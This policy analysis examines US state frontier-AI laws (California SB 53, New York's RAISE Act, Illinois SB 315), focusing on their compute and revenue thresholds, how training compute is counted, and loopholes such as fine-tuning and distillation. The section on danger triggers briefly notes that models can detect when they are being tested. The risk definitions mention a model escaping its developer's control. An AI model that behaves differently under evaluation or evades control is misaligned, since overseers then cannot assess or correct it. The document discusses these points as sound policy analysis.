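# Fixed Thresholds in AI Transparency and Incident-Reporting Laws

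## How standing-duty AI laws work and where they draw lines

California, New York and Illinois each have a law regulating the companies that train the largest artificial intelligence models. The three laws share most of their wording. Each requires a company to publish basic facts about every major model it releases and to report certain serious incidents to the state. The biggest companies must also publish a document explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their own models in-house. Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit. No company needs a state's safety approval before releasing a model.

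The laws apply to foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT. A developer trains a foundation model on a very broad body of data, and the developer or other firms can then adapt it to many tasks. During training, a computer runs data through the model and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to improve its outputs. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for decimals.

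All three laws define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A machine performing a billion billion operations every second would need a little over three years to do that many. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year is a large frontier developer and has considerably more duties.

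### Danger triggers and standing duties

A danger trigger is a threshold that counts as a sign of danger when crossed and requires no action before then. AI companies' own safety policies largely work this way. In early 2025, for example, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had a policy that required stricter protections (called ASL-3) only once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

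A standing duty applies continuously or on a fixed schedule, whether or not anyone has seen a sign of danger. For example, a large frontier developer in California must review its safety document at least once a year.

A trigger works only if someone notices that it has been crossed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) records how two developers judged this in 2025. In late February, OpenAI rated its risk levels as medium for weapons, cybersecurity and model autonomy. By April, it was writing that, based on several biology tests, its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would cross its "high" threshold. Anthropic warned in February that its next model might well need the ASL-3 protections. In May, it applied them to Claude Opus 4 without establishing whether the model needed them,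 because it could not rule that out. Evidence also suggests that models can often detect when they are being tested, in which case the tests may understate what a model would do in use.

A government entitled to information only after a threshold was crossed would have had no right to any during that climb. The public did learn of it, because the companies chose to publish. Where danger may build gradually, the main advantage of a standing duty is that reports arrive along the way, without an official first having to decide that things have become dangerous.

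Standing duties have drawbacks too. Every covered company must pay to comply even in years without incidents, and some scholars warn of "transparency washing", in which disclosure becomes an end in itself and leads to nothing more substantial. Bommasani and colleagues respond to the concern about cost by noting that companies already produce much of this information for their own use. To address transparency washing, they propose making disclosures public, so that journalists and researchers can act on them, and planning in advance how decisions will use them. These proposals are reasonable, but they help less with the incident reports and in-house risk summaries, which go confidentially to a state office.

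### The reasoning behind California's law

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and more demanding AI safety bill, and asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to advise on what the state should do. Their working group published the final version of the California Report on June 17, 2025, and did not endorse any particular bill in it.

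The case for standing duties centers on a problem that the working group took from an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who called it the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early, on thin evidence, may impose useless or unnecessary measures, but those that wait may be unprepared, for instance after a sudden leap in what models can do. Because the worry includes sudden leaps, the case for standing duties does not depend on danger rising smoothly.

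The working group recommended policies that produce evidence. AI companies hold much of the relevant knowledge, and their voluntary disclosure had been patchy. A 2024 index gave major developers an average score of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects in the world. Bommasani and colleagues drew a comparison with tobacco and oil companies, whose internal research reached the public late or in distorted form, but added that they were not accusing AI companies of the same motives. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting design as one that trusts companies to choose their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute,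 also supports starting with compulsory disclosure, on the grounds that AI develops too quickly for detailed rules to keep up.

On incident reporting, the working group looked to government systems that collect incident reports in aviation, vaccines and cybersecurity. It advised starting with a narrow set of harms and widening the criteria as reports came in, because overly broad criteria elsewhere had buried important reports among trivial ones. It also warned that companies and practitioners often fail to report even when the law requires it.

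Its advice on thresholds was more guarded. It defined a threshold as a simple rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whatever exceeds it. Most risks vary continuously, so a threshold imposes a single cutoff on something that has no natural break. The quantity might be a property of the company (such as its headcount), the cost of building the model, the model's performance on tests, or its reach among users. Bommasani and colleagues cautioned against ordinary measures of company size because small firms can build influential and risky models, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. They also advised against using training compute alone. If lawmakers use it at all, they wrote, it may work best as an "initial filter", an easy way to pick out the companies that deserve a closer look.

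SB 53 follows this advice only in part. Its lighter duties depend on compute alone, while its heavier ones depend on both compute and revenue. The working group foresaw that a size threshold would cover large firms from other industries that are only trying out AI. Combining revenue with compute avoids that problem but does not solve the DeepSeek problem.

### The three laws and their dates

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. In the opening of the law's text (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the Legislature found that leading developers already published safety documents voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently, so reporting had to become mandatory and standardized. It also wanted timely incident reports so that the government could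 monitor and respond to dangerous capabilities if they emerged. Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

New York enacted its RAISE Act in 2025, then repealed and rewrote the operative text. The rewritten version takes effect on January 1, 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Some summaries still use figures from the older version. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives New York a threshold of $100 million in computing costs and a harm threshold of 100 people. The rewritten text has neither and uses the same numbers as California. Reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced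 a dedicated unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, saying that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", as the Daily Herald reported. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes effect in stages from January 1, 2027. Large developers must file a disclosure statement from that day. The safety framework and audit requirements begin a year later, on January 1, 2028, except that a company that becomes a large frontier developer after that gets 90 days. Transparency reports, in-house risk summaries and incident reports have no separate start date, so those duties begin when the act takes effect. During 2027, a large developer must therefore summarize risk assessments made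 under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This will probably matter little, since California already requires a framework and New York will from January. Incident reports go to both the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and the attorney general.

### What each duty depends on

These laws use three kinds of fixed line. Coverage thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million determine who is covered. A severity threshold sets how much harm counts. The laws address "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. The listed kinds are expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight,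 and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. A closed list of four "critical safety incidents" determines which events a developer must report.

| Duty | Who owes it | Harm it concerns | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report | Every frontier developer (over 10^26 operations) | None specified | At each release of a new or substantially modified frontier model |
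| Risk summaries within that report | Large frontier developers (also over $500 million) | Catastrophic risk | At each such release |
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic risk | Continuously, with a yearly review; material changes published within 30 days |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic risk | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
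| Critical safety incident report | Every frontier developer | Death or bodily injury for two of the four listed events, catastrophic risk for the other two | Within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois; within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Independent audit (Illinois) | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic risk, through the framework | Yearly, from 2028 |
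| Disclosure statement (New York and Illinois) | Large frontier developers | None specified | Before operating in the state; renewed every two years in New York, yearly in Illinois |

A frontier developer's duties depend heavily on whether its revenue is above the threshold. A developer below it must publish a report that gives its website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on them. The report need not cover the model's dangers. It is also required only when outsiders get access to a model, so a smaller developer that keeps a powerful model for its own use must report incidents to the state but has no duty to report regularly on risk. In New York and Illinois, only large frontier developers face civil penalties for a missing document or an unreported incident (up to $1 million for a first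 violation, up to $3 million for later ones).

The in-house risk summaries are due every three months by default, but a large developer in California can choose a different reasonable schedule by notifying the state. In New York and Illinois, the state agency must agree to any alternative schedule. The Illinois audit covers the section of the act that contains the framework, the transparency reports and the in-house summaries. Incident reporting is in another section, so the auditor has no mandate to check whether a company filed the incident reports it owed.

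### Whether the lines are hidden triggers

A company has no duties under these laws until it trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It may therefore seem that the duties do depend on a signal, and that lawmakers just picked one that is easy to count.

The strongest objection to that conclusion is that a coverage threshold only allocates a burden. Bommasani and colleagues draw a parallel with employment law, where federal rules excuse businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping. Nobody takes this as a finding that small employers treat their workers well. Once an AI company is covered, it must complete yearly reviews and quarterly summaries without any further signal. Compute also suits this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training begins and so know its duties in advance, whereas test results are available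 only once the model exists. In its findings, the California Legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but it conceded that their models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need further legislation. Lawmakers would be unlikely to write that about models below 10^26 if they thought danger started there.

It is less clear how far the objection reaches. Bommasani and colleagues note that policymakers have often chosen training compute because they treat it as a proxy for capability, misuse or harm, so the compute threshold reflects some judgment about danger. The severity threshold and the incident list sort harms and events rather than dividing a burden among companies. An incident report is due only after one of the four listed events has happened, which makes it the closest thing in these laws to an ordinary danger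 trigger, although the duty to watch for incidents never lapses. The frameworks also contain triggers, since each large developer must describe the capability thresholds it uses to decide when a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

A developer whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, 10% below the 10^26 threshold, does not have to report incidents under any of the three laws, whatever the model can do. This remains true even if users later discover that the model is far more dangerous than anyone expected, because its training compute has not changed. California and Illinois encourage frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models, but this company does not count as a frontier developer.

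## Measuring whether a model was trained with enough compute to be covered

To estimate training compute in advance, a developer needs the size of its model and the amount of data the model will learn from. Language models learn from tokens, the short pieces of text (often a word or part of a word) into which developers split their data. In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter (another name for a weight), one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The standard estimate is therefore:

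training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

This formula counts only active parameters, the ones a model uses to process a given token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so training them takes far less compute than their size suggests. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, close to the 3.4 × 10^24 listed by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, about 18 times too much.

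Suppose a model has 500 billion active parameters and is trained on 20 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations, so none of the three state laws covers it at this point.

The total under SB 53 includes pre-training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialized set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as math problems, and training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. If the developer uses 5 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total rises from 6 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model.

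Leaving out the compute the model uses to produce its attempts during reinforcement learning could reverse that result. Producing attempts takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from them takes about six. If the model learns once from every token it produces, a quarter of the reinforcement learning compute goes to producing attempts. Without that quarter, the total is 9.75 × 10^25, just under the 10^26 threshold. Producing attempts is plainly part of reinforcement learning, so a developer would be unwise to leave it out, but SB 53 has no accounting rules that settle such questions.

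A developer can be covered long before its total compute reaches 10^26 operations, because starting to train a frontier model is enough (Mayer Brown, 2025). The act's definition of a frontier developer also includes compute that a person intends to use. A developer that plans both pre-training and the extra reinforcement learning from the outset is therefore covered from the first day of pre-training. If it decides to add the reinforcement learning only after seeing disappointing results, it is covered later.

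The developer can also check the formula's result against an estimate based on its hardware. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in a large training run. At that rate, 100,000 of them would pass 10^26 operations in about a month.

### Fine-tuning another developer's model

Training compute is harder to count when one company pre-trains a model and another continues its training. *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) suggests that the statute seems to require a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model to include the compute the original developer used. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the count as cumulative.

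Suppose an open-weight model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and a travel company adds 10^21 so it can answer customers' questions. If the earlier compute counts, the travel company has made a frontier model by adding only 1/200,000 as much compute as the original training used. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively. He presents this as a problem for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but the lighter duties apply regardless of revenue, so a ten-person startup that fine-tuned the same model would also have to publish a transparency report and report incidents. The startup might not know it had these duties, because developers do not always disclose their training compute, and Alibaba has not done so for Qwen.

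If the earlier compute does not count, the law would exempt the travel company and the startup, which seems right, but it would also exempt a company that builds its whole business on adapting powerful open-weight models. Curl names Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI as application developers that could avoid the law this way while offering abilities at or near the frontier.

The definition of a frontier developer gives the second reading some support that Curl does not discuss. It refers to the compute that the person has used or intends to use, and the travel company has used only 10^21 operations. But the definition also refers back to the specification for a frontier model, which includes the original training run, so a court could adopt either reading.

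The Airbnb example is not yet close to happening. In Epoch AI's list, which runs to September 2025, the highest estimate for any Qwen model is 1.5 × 10^25 operations. Even on the cumulative reading, Airbnb would have had to add 8.5 × 10^25 operations to that model to reach 10^26, which is more than the whole pre-training run in the worked example. The dispute will matter in practice once someone releases the weights of a model above or close to the threshold.

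Lawmakers have written clearer rules for fine-tuning. Under SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to a California Assembly analysis. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models generally treat a company that modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The travel company would be exempt under either rule.

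Curl proposes counting cumulative compute but restricting the term "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, which would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. That would fix the worst cases but create a new dispute over what "substantial" means. He also expects California's Department of Technology to make the change, although the department can only advise the Legislature, according to the Assembly's analysis of SB 53.

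### Distillation and compute spent in use

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student can come close to the teacher's ability with far less training compute. Curl warns that a company could bypass SB 53 by training a large teacher and distilling it into a student that falls below the threshold.

A company that trains a large "teacher" model and uses it to train a smaller "student" avoids only some of the law's duties. Suppose it spends 3 × 10^26 operations on a teacher that it keeps for internal use, then releases a student trained with 2 × 10^25. Training the teacher makes the company a frontier developer, so it must report critical safety incidents. If its revenue is high enough, it must also publish a framework and summarize the risks of using the teacher in-house. But it doesn't have to publish a transparency report for the student,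 which is the model the public uses. A company that instead pays for access to another developer's model and trains on its answers may never come near 10^26 itself, in which case it has none of these duties. Curl suggests adding the teacher's compute to the student's, but concedes that this would be hard to trace.

The count also leaves out compute used after training, when a model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce many answers and pick the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that an ability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 in one that uses longer reasoning or repeated attempts, though this is more an illustration than a measurement. The model in the worked example uses about 10^12 operations for each token it writes, so 100 attempts at a hard problem, with 100,000 tokens of reasoning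 in each, take about 10^19 operations. This compute is awkward for a threshold to cover because it is only a ten-millionth of the threshold, and a user can decide to use it long after the developer has finished counting.

*Beyond Training* also cites Pistillo and Villalobos's list of four ways to build a highly capable model while staying under a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and using more compute when running the model. A cumulative count could cover the first three if the earlier developer's compute is known, but it could not cover the fourth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that reinforcement learning and compute used to run models have become more important relative to pre-training. SB 53's drafters accounted for reinforcement learning but not for the compute used to run models.

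### How many models are above the threshold

The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. The largest training run on Epoch AI's list at that time was for OpenAI's GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10^25, so the order's reporting threshold was about five times higher than the largest known run. In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model on the list to pass the threshold.

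By September 2025, the list included three models above the threshold: Grok 3 (3.5 × 10^26), Grok 4 (5 × 10^26) and GPT-4.5 (2.1 × 10^26). Another Epoch AI dataset, which covers models above 10^25, lists GPT-4.5 below the threshold, at 6.4 × 10^25. It also lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 above the threshold, at a "speculative" 1.5 × 10^26, with a plausible range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. As of September 2026, more than a year after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run.

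Forecasts are much higher than the number of models observed so far. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Epoch AI projected the size of the largest training run from trends in spending, chip prices and training time, then estimated how many other models would exceed the threshold by assuming that training compute would be distributed below the largest run as it has been since 2010. The low and high scenarios gave 10 and 80 models for 2027, and 61 and 528 for 2030. These projections count a base model and its later versions as one model, but each substantially modified version needs its own transparency report, so the number of reports could be much higher.

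Commentators disagree on whether SB 53 covers any existing model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that, by outside estimates, only a few models exceeded the threshold. An article on JD Supra, a legal commentary site, repeated Epoch AI's forecast that about 30 models would exceed it by 2027. But Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* states that no current model meets the threshold, which it puts "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs.

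Brookings is almost certainly wrong that no finished model has crossed the threshold. GPT-4 was within a factor of five of it in 2023, and both of Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 3 are more than three times the threshold. The article also counts five to eight companies as currently covered by the law. If there were no finished frontier models, that count could be right only if each company had already begun training one.

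Epoch AI calculates training compute directly when a developer publishes the number of parameters and tokens, or the number of chips and the training time. Otherwise, it often estimates compute from test scores. Its researchers fit a curve relating compute to scores for models whose compute they know, then use the curve to estimate the undisclosed model's compute from its scores. When they tested this method on models with known compute, hiding the true figures, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 operations, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

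Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives every entry a margin of error, which is a factor of 3 if the researchers are "confident", 10 if they consider it "likely" and 30 if it is "speculative". For the worked example, at 1.1 × 10^26, even the narrowest margin would run from 3.7 × 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^26. Outsiders can therefore be reasonably confident that xAI's two models are above the threshold, but they can say little about which side of it a model close to it falls on.

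Regulators have few ways to verify how much compute a model was trained with. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none of the regimes it reviewed had an independent technical way to check that reported compute is accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant training run. The state laws do not require the basic transparency report to include training compute. When a company publishes no report for a new model, the public cannot tell whether the model fell below the threshold or the company broke the law. The company's training records would show which is true, so any serious check requires access to them.

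### Why a fixed number drifts in both directions

As training budgets grow, more models cross a fixed threshold. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. At that pace, a developer whose largest run used 2 × 10^25 operations reaches the threshold a year later. Growth may have become less regular recently. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies using large amounts of compute to test training methods before committing to huge pre-training runs. But total spending is still rising. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

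Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let developers reach the same ability with less compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, from October 2026. It pools four earlier estimates and puts the efficiency gain at about 2.5 times a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. Its main source uses the prices of open-weight models to estimate how quickly the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on a graduate-level science test has fallen. The other three sources concern training. This mixture is not ideal for a threshold on training compute, and Tadepalli notes that existing estimates differ by a factor of ten.

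Estimates are much higher when they use only the most efficient models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) selected models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some level of ability with less training compute than any model before them. In a line fitted to these models, the compute required falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. This includes gains from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, whereas a standard earlier estimate, published by Epoch AI in 2024, covered only pre-training. It found that the required compute halved every 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14), or fell a little under threefold a year.

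Estimates based on a few record-setting models can be fragile. If one model matches another with a fifth of the compute and comes out a month later, compounding that gain over a year gives 5^12, or about 240 million times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns against this mistake. MIRI fits a line over three years, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. But the most efficient developers may matter more to a regulator than the average one, because even one of them could build a dangerous model below the compute threshold.

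The table uses these rates to show how much compute would be needed later to train a model with the same ability as one that needed exactly 10^26 operations at the start of 2026, when SB 53 took effect.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Start of 2027 | Start of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, low end | 1.5 times | 6.7 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| Tadepalli, central | 2.5 times | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
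| Tadepalli, high end | 7.5 times | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| MIRI, low end | 16 times | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| MIRI, high end | 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

Even at the slowest rate, a developer could match the 2026 model two years later with less than half the threshold amount of compute. At MIRI's fastest rate, it would need less than a thousandth of that amount.

Efficiency gains may not help all developers equally. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed key innovations from models one by one to measure each one's contribution. Earlier research had estimated that pre-training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but at small scales they could account for a gain of less than 100 times. Most of the rest appears only in large training runs, and much of it comes from the move to the transformer,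 the design behind today's language models. This suggests that hobbyists and university groups have gained much less than the overall estimate implies. It is less reassuring about companies just under 10^26, whose runs are enormous compared with those in the experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected to keep building larger models. If compute became scarce, they might look for methods that suit small runs instead.

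The two kinds of drift have led researchers to opposite recommendations. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either handle a large number of models or raise the threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that the threshold must fall once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. The recommendations serve different aims. A threshold meant to confine the burden to the few leading companies should rise with their budgets. But if the aim is to cover every model that could, say, help a novice make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve, because the danger depends on what a model can do, not on how many competitors have larger computers. Lawmakers in all three states had both aims to some degree, and a single threshold cannot fully serve both because they require moving it in opposite directions.

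The compute threshold can leave leading open-weight models uncovered. Epoch AI's 2025 figures for three of them, DeepSeek-V3, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Zhipu AI's GLM 4.5, lie between 3 × 10^24 and 4.4 × 10^24 operations, which is 23 to 33 times below the threshold and more than 100 times below Grok 4. Yet Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones in ability by only about four months since January. In October 2026, the institute put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Newer open-weight models may well have used more compute than those of 2025. Still, a developer that stays below 10^26 operations while remaining half a year behind the leaders will soon have a model as capable as ones that the laws cover today, and will not have to report on it.

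### Whether compute still indicates ability

The debate over using compute as a proxy for danger took shape in 2024. *Training Compute Thresholds*, by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, argued for it on the grounds that compute rises with a model's ability, developers can calculate it before training or release, and it is simple and can in principle be checked by others. Compute also rises with cost, so a high threshold exempts small companies. Like the California working group a year later, Heim and Koessler recommended compute only as a first filter. Sara Hooker countered in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly. Small models were regularly outperforming larger ones from a year or two before, and techniques applied after pre-training could add a great deal of ability with very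 little compute.

Supporters in 2025 cited much the same practical advantages. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argued that compute thresholds are objective and can be applied early, but acknowledged that they measure risk only indirectly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) emphasized that the burden would be low because only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

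Developers can still calculate their compute in advance, and nobody reaches 10^26 operations by accident or on a small budget. But the measure looks less objective than claimed, because Epoch AI has published two figures for GPT-4.5, one above the threshold and one below it, and lawyers cannot be sure whose compute counts after fine-tuning. The threshold may also soon cover more runs than its supporters had in mind.

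Training compute is still related to a model's ability, but less closely than before. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still names compute as one of three main drivers of progress, along with algorithms and data. Epoch AI's researchers can infer training compute from test scores to within a factor of about two, which would be impossible if the two were unrelated. But they achieve that accuracy only by comparing models of similar efficiency, and they do not use the method on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, whose scores depend heavily on the compute used to run them.

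Grok 4 is the clearest individual case. Epoch AI's combined index of test results gave it 147.4, with an interval of 144.6 to 150.0. OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month later, scored 150.0. Transformer describes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 as smaller models and reports a suspicion that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements its rivals had. So the largest known training run produced a very good model, but probably not the best one available that summer. A filter that catches models like this is useful. But the state laws have no second step for models the filter misses, and Heim and Koessler expected other evidence to serve that purpose.

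### The rules in the European Union and South Korea

The EU's AI Act has such a second step. Its threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the three states' threshold. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above that level and could not rule out another 22. A model above the threshold is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk, and its provider must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents.

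The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and can then try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model does not pose systemic risk despite the compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including its test results, the size and quality of its training data, and its number of business and individual users. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* notes that the Commission can also update the threshold. The act's recitals, which explain how to read it, count the compute used to generate synthetic training data. This covers part of the compute used in distillation, the part the teacher model uses to produce examples, which SB 53 does not list.

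South Korea's law is closer to those of the American states. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, requires operators of AI systems above a compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the systems' lives. A presidential decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations.

Before its reinforcement learning, the model in the worked example would therefore face the EU's heavier duties unless its developer could rebut the presumption, but it would fall below the thresholds in California, New York, Illinois and South Korea. An open-weight model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations falls below all five thresholds, however capable it is, and only the European Commission could cover it anyway, by designating it.

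## Checking whether the developer earns enough to owe the full duties

All three laws impose some duties on every frontier developer and the rest only on large frontier developers. SB 53 (text archived by AGORA), the RAISE Act (text from the New York State Senate) and the Illinois act (text from the Illinois General Assembly) all define a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

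Gross revenue is what a company takes in from its business before subtracting costs, so a company that loses billions can still be far above the threshold. Money raised from investors does not count. Revenue from products other than AI and from sales outside the state does.

An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, anyone the developer controls, or anyone under the same control, whether directly or through intermediaries. A laboratory with $20 million in sales is therefore a large frontier developer if its parent company had $2 billion in sales of any kind, and moving the laboratory into a separate subsidiary would not change that. An outside investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the laboratory. None of the acts defines "control", so whether a large minority stake qualifies could be disputed.

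### What a developer below the line still owes

| Subject | Frontier developer with $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report at release | Basic facts about the model | Also summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Frontier AI framework | None | Must publish it, follow it and review it yearly |
| Risks from in-house use | No summaries | Regular summaries to the state |
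| Critical safety incidents | Must report them | Must report them |
| False statements | Must not mislead about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk | Also must not mislead about compliance with its framework |
| Employees who raise concerns (California and Illinois) | Must not silence or punish them, and must tell them their rights | Also needs an anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Disclosure statement and fee (New York and Illinois) | None | Required |
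| Independent audit (Illinois) | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Fines for breaking these rules | None in the acts | Up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois |

As the last row shows, a smaller frontier developer that conceals a critical safety incident or lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law in all three states but faces no fine under any of the acts, which weakens the provisions in the other rows.

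California's employee protections are stronger. An employee responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents can sue any frontier developer for retaliation, whatever its revenue, and the court can order the developer to stop retaliating and pay the employee's legal fees. New York's original act had similar protections, but the 2026 rewrite removed them, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

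### How the number became $500 million

SB 53's supporters described it as a bill for wealthy companies. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for senators, includes a statement from the office of the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that it covered only "well-resourced AI companies at the frontier". Secure AI Project, one of the sponsors, wrote that companies training models with more than 10^26 operations were spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, so the bill would not burden smaller ones.

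An early draft of California's SB 53 had no dollar threshold, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. A later version set a revenue threshold of $100 million, and the text as amended on September 5, 2025 set it at $500 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the increase among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Other changes removed a requirement for independent audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and gave frontier developers below the revenue threshold a simpler transparency report.

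The changes were large enough to send the bill back to committee. CalMatters' transcript of the September 11 hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), shows that the chair allowed each side two witnesses, with two minutes each. The Assembly passed the bill 45 to 7 the next day. Its members had about a week to consider the $500 million figure, which looks more like the result of bargaining than an estimate of which companies could afford to comply.

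Some opponents of the bill objected to any revenue test. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups argued that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size". They cited the California working group's warning against thresholds based on company size, including its DeepSeek example. They also asked for 60 days to fix violations before any penalty. Anthropic supported the bill and defended the exemption, writing that smaller companies were "less likely to develop powerful models" and should not carry unnecessary burdens.

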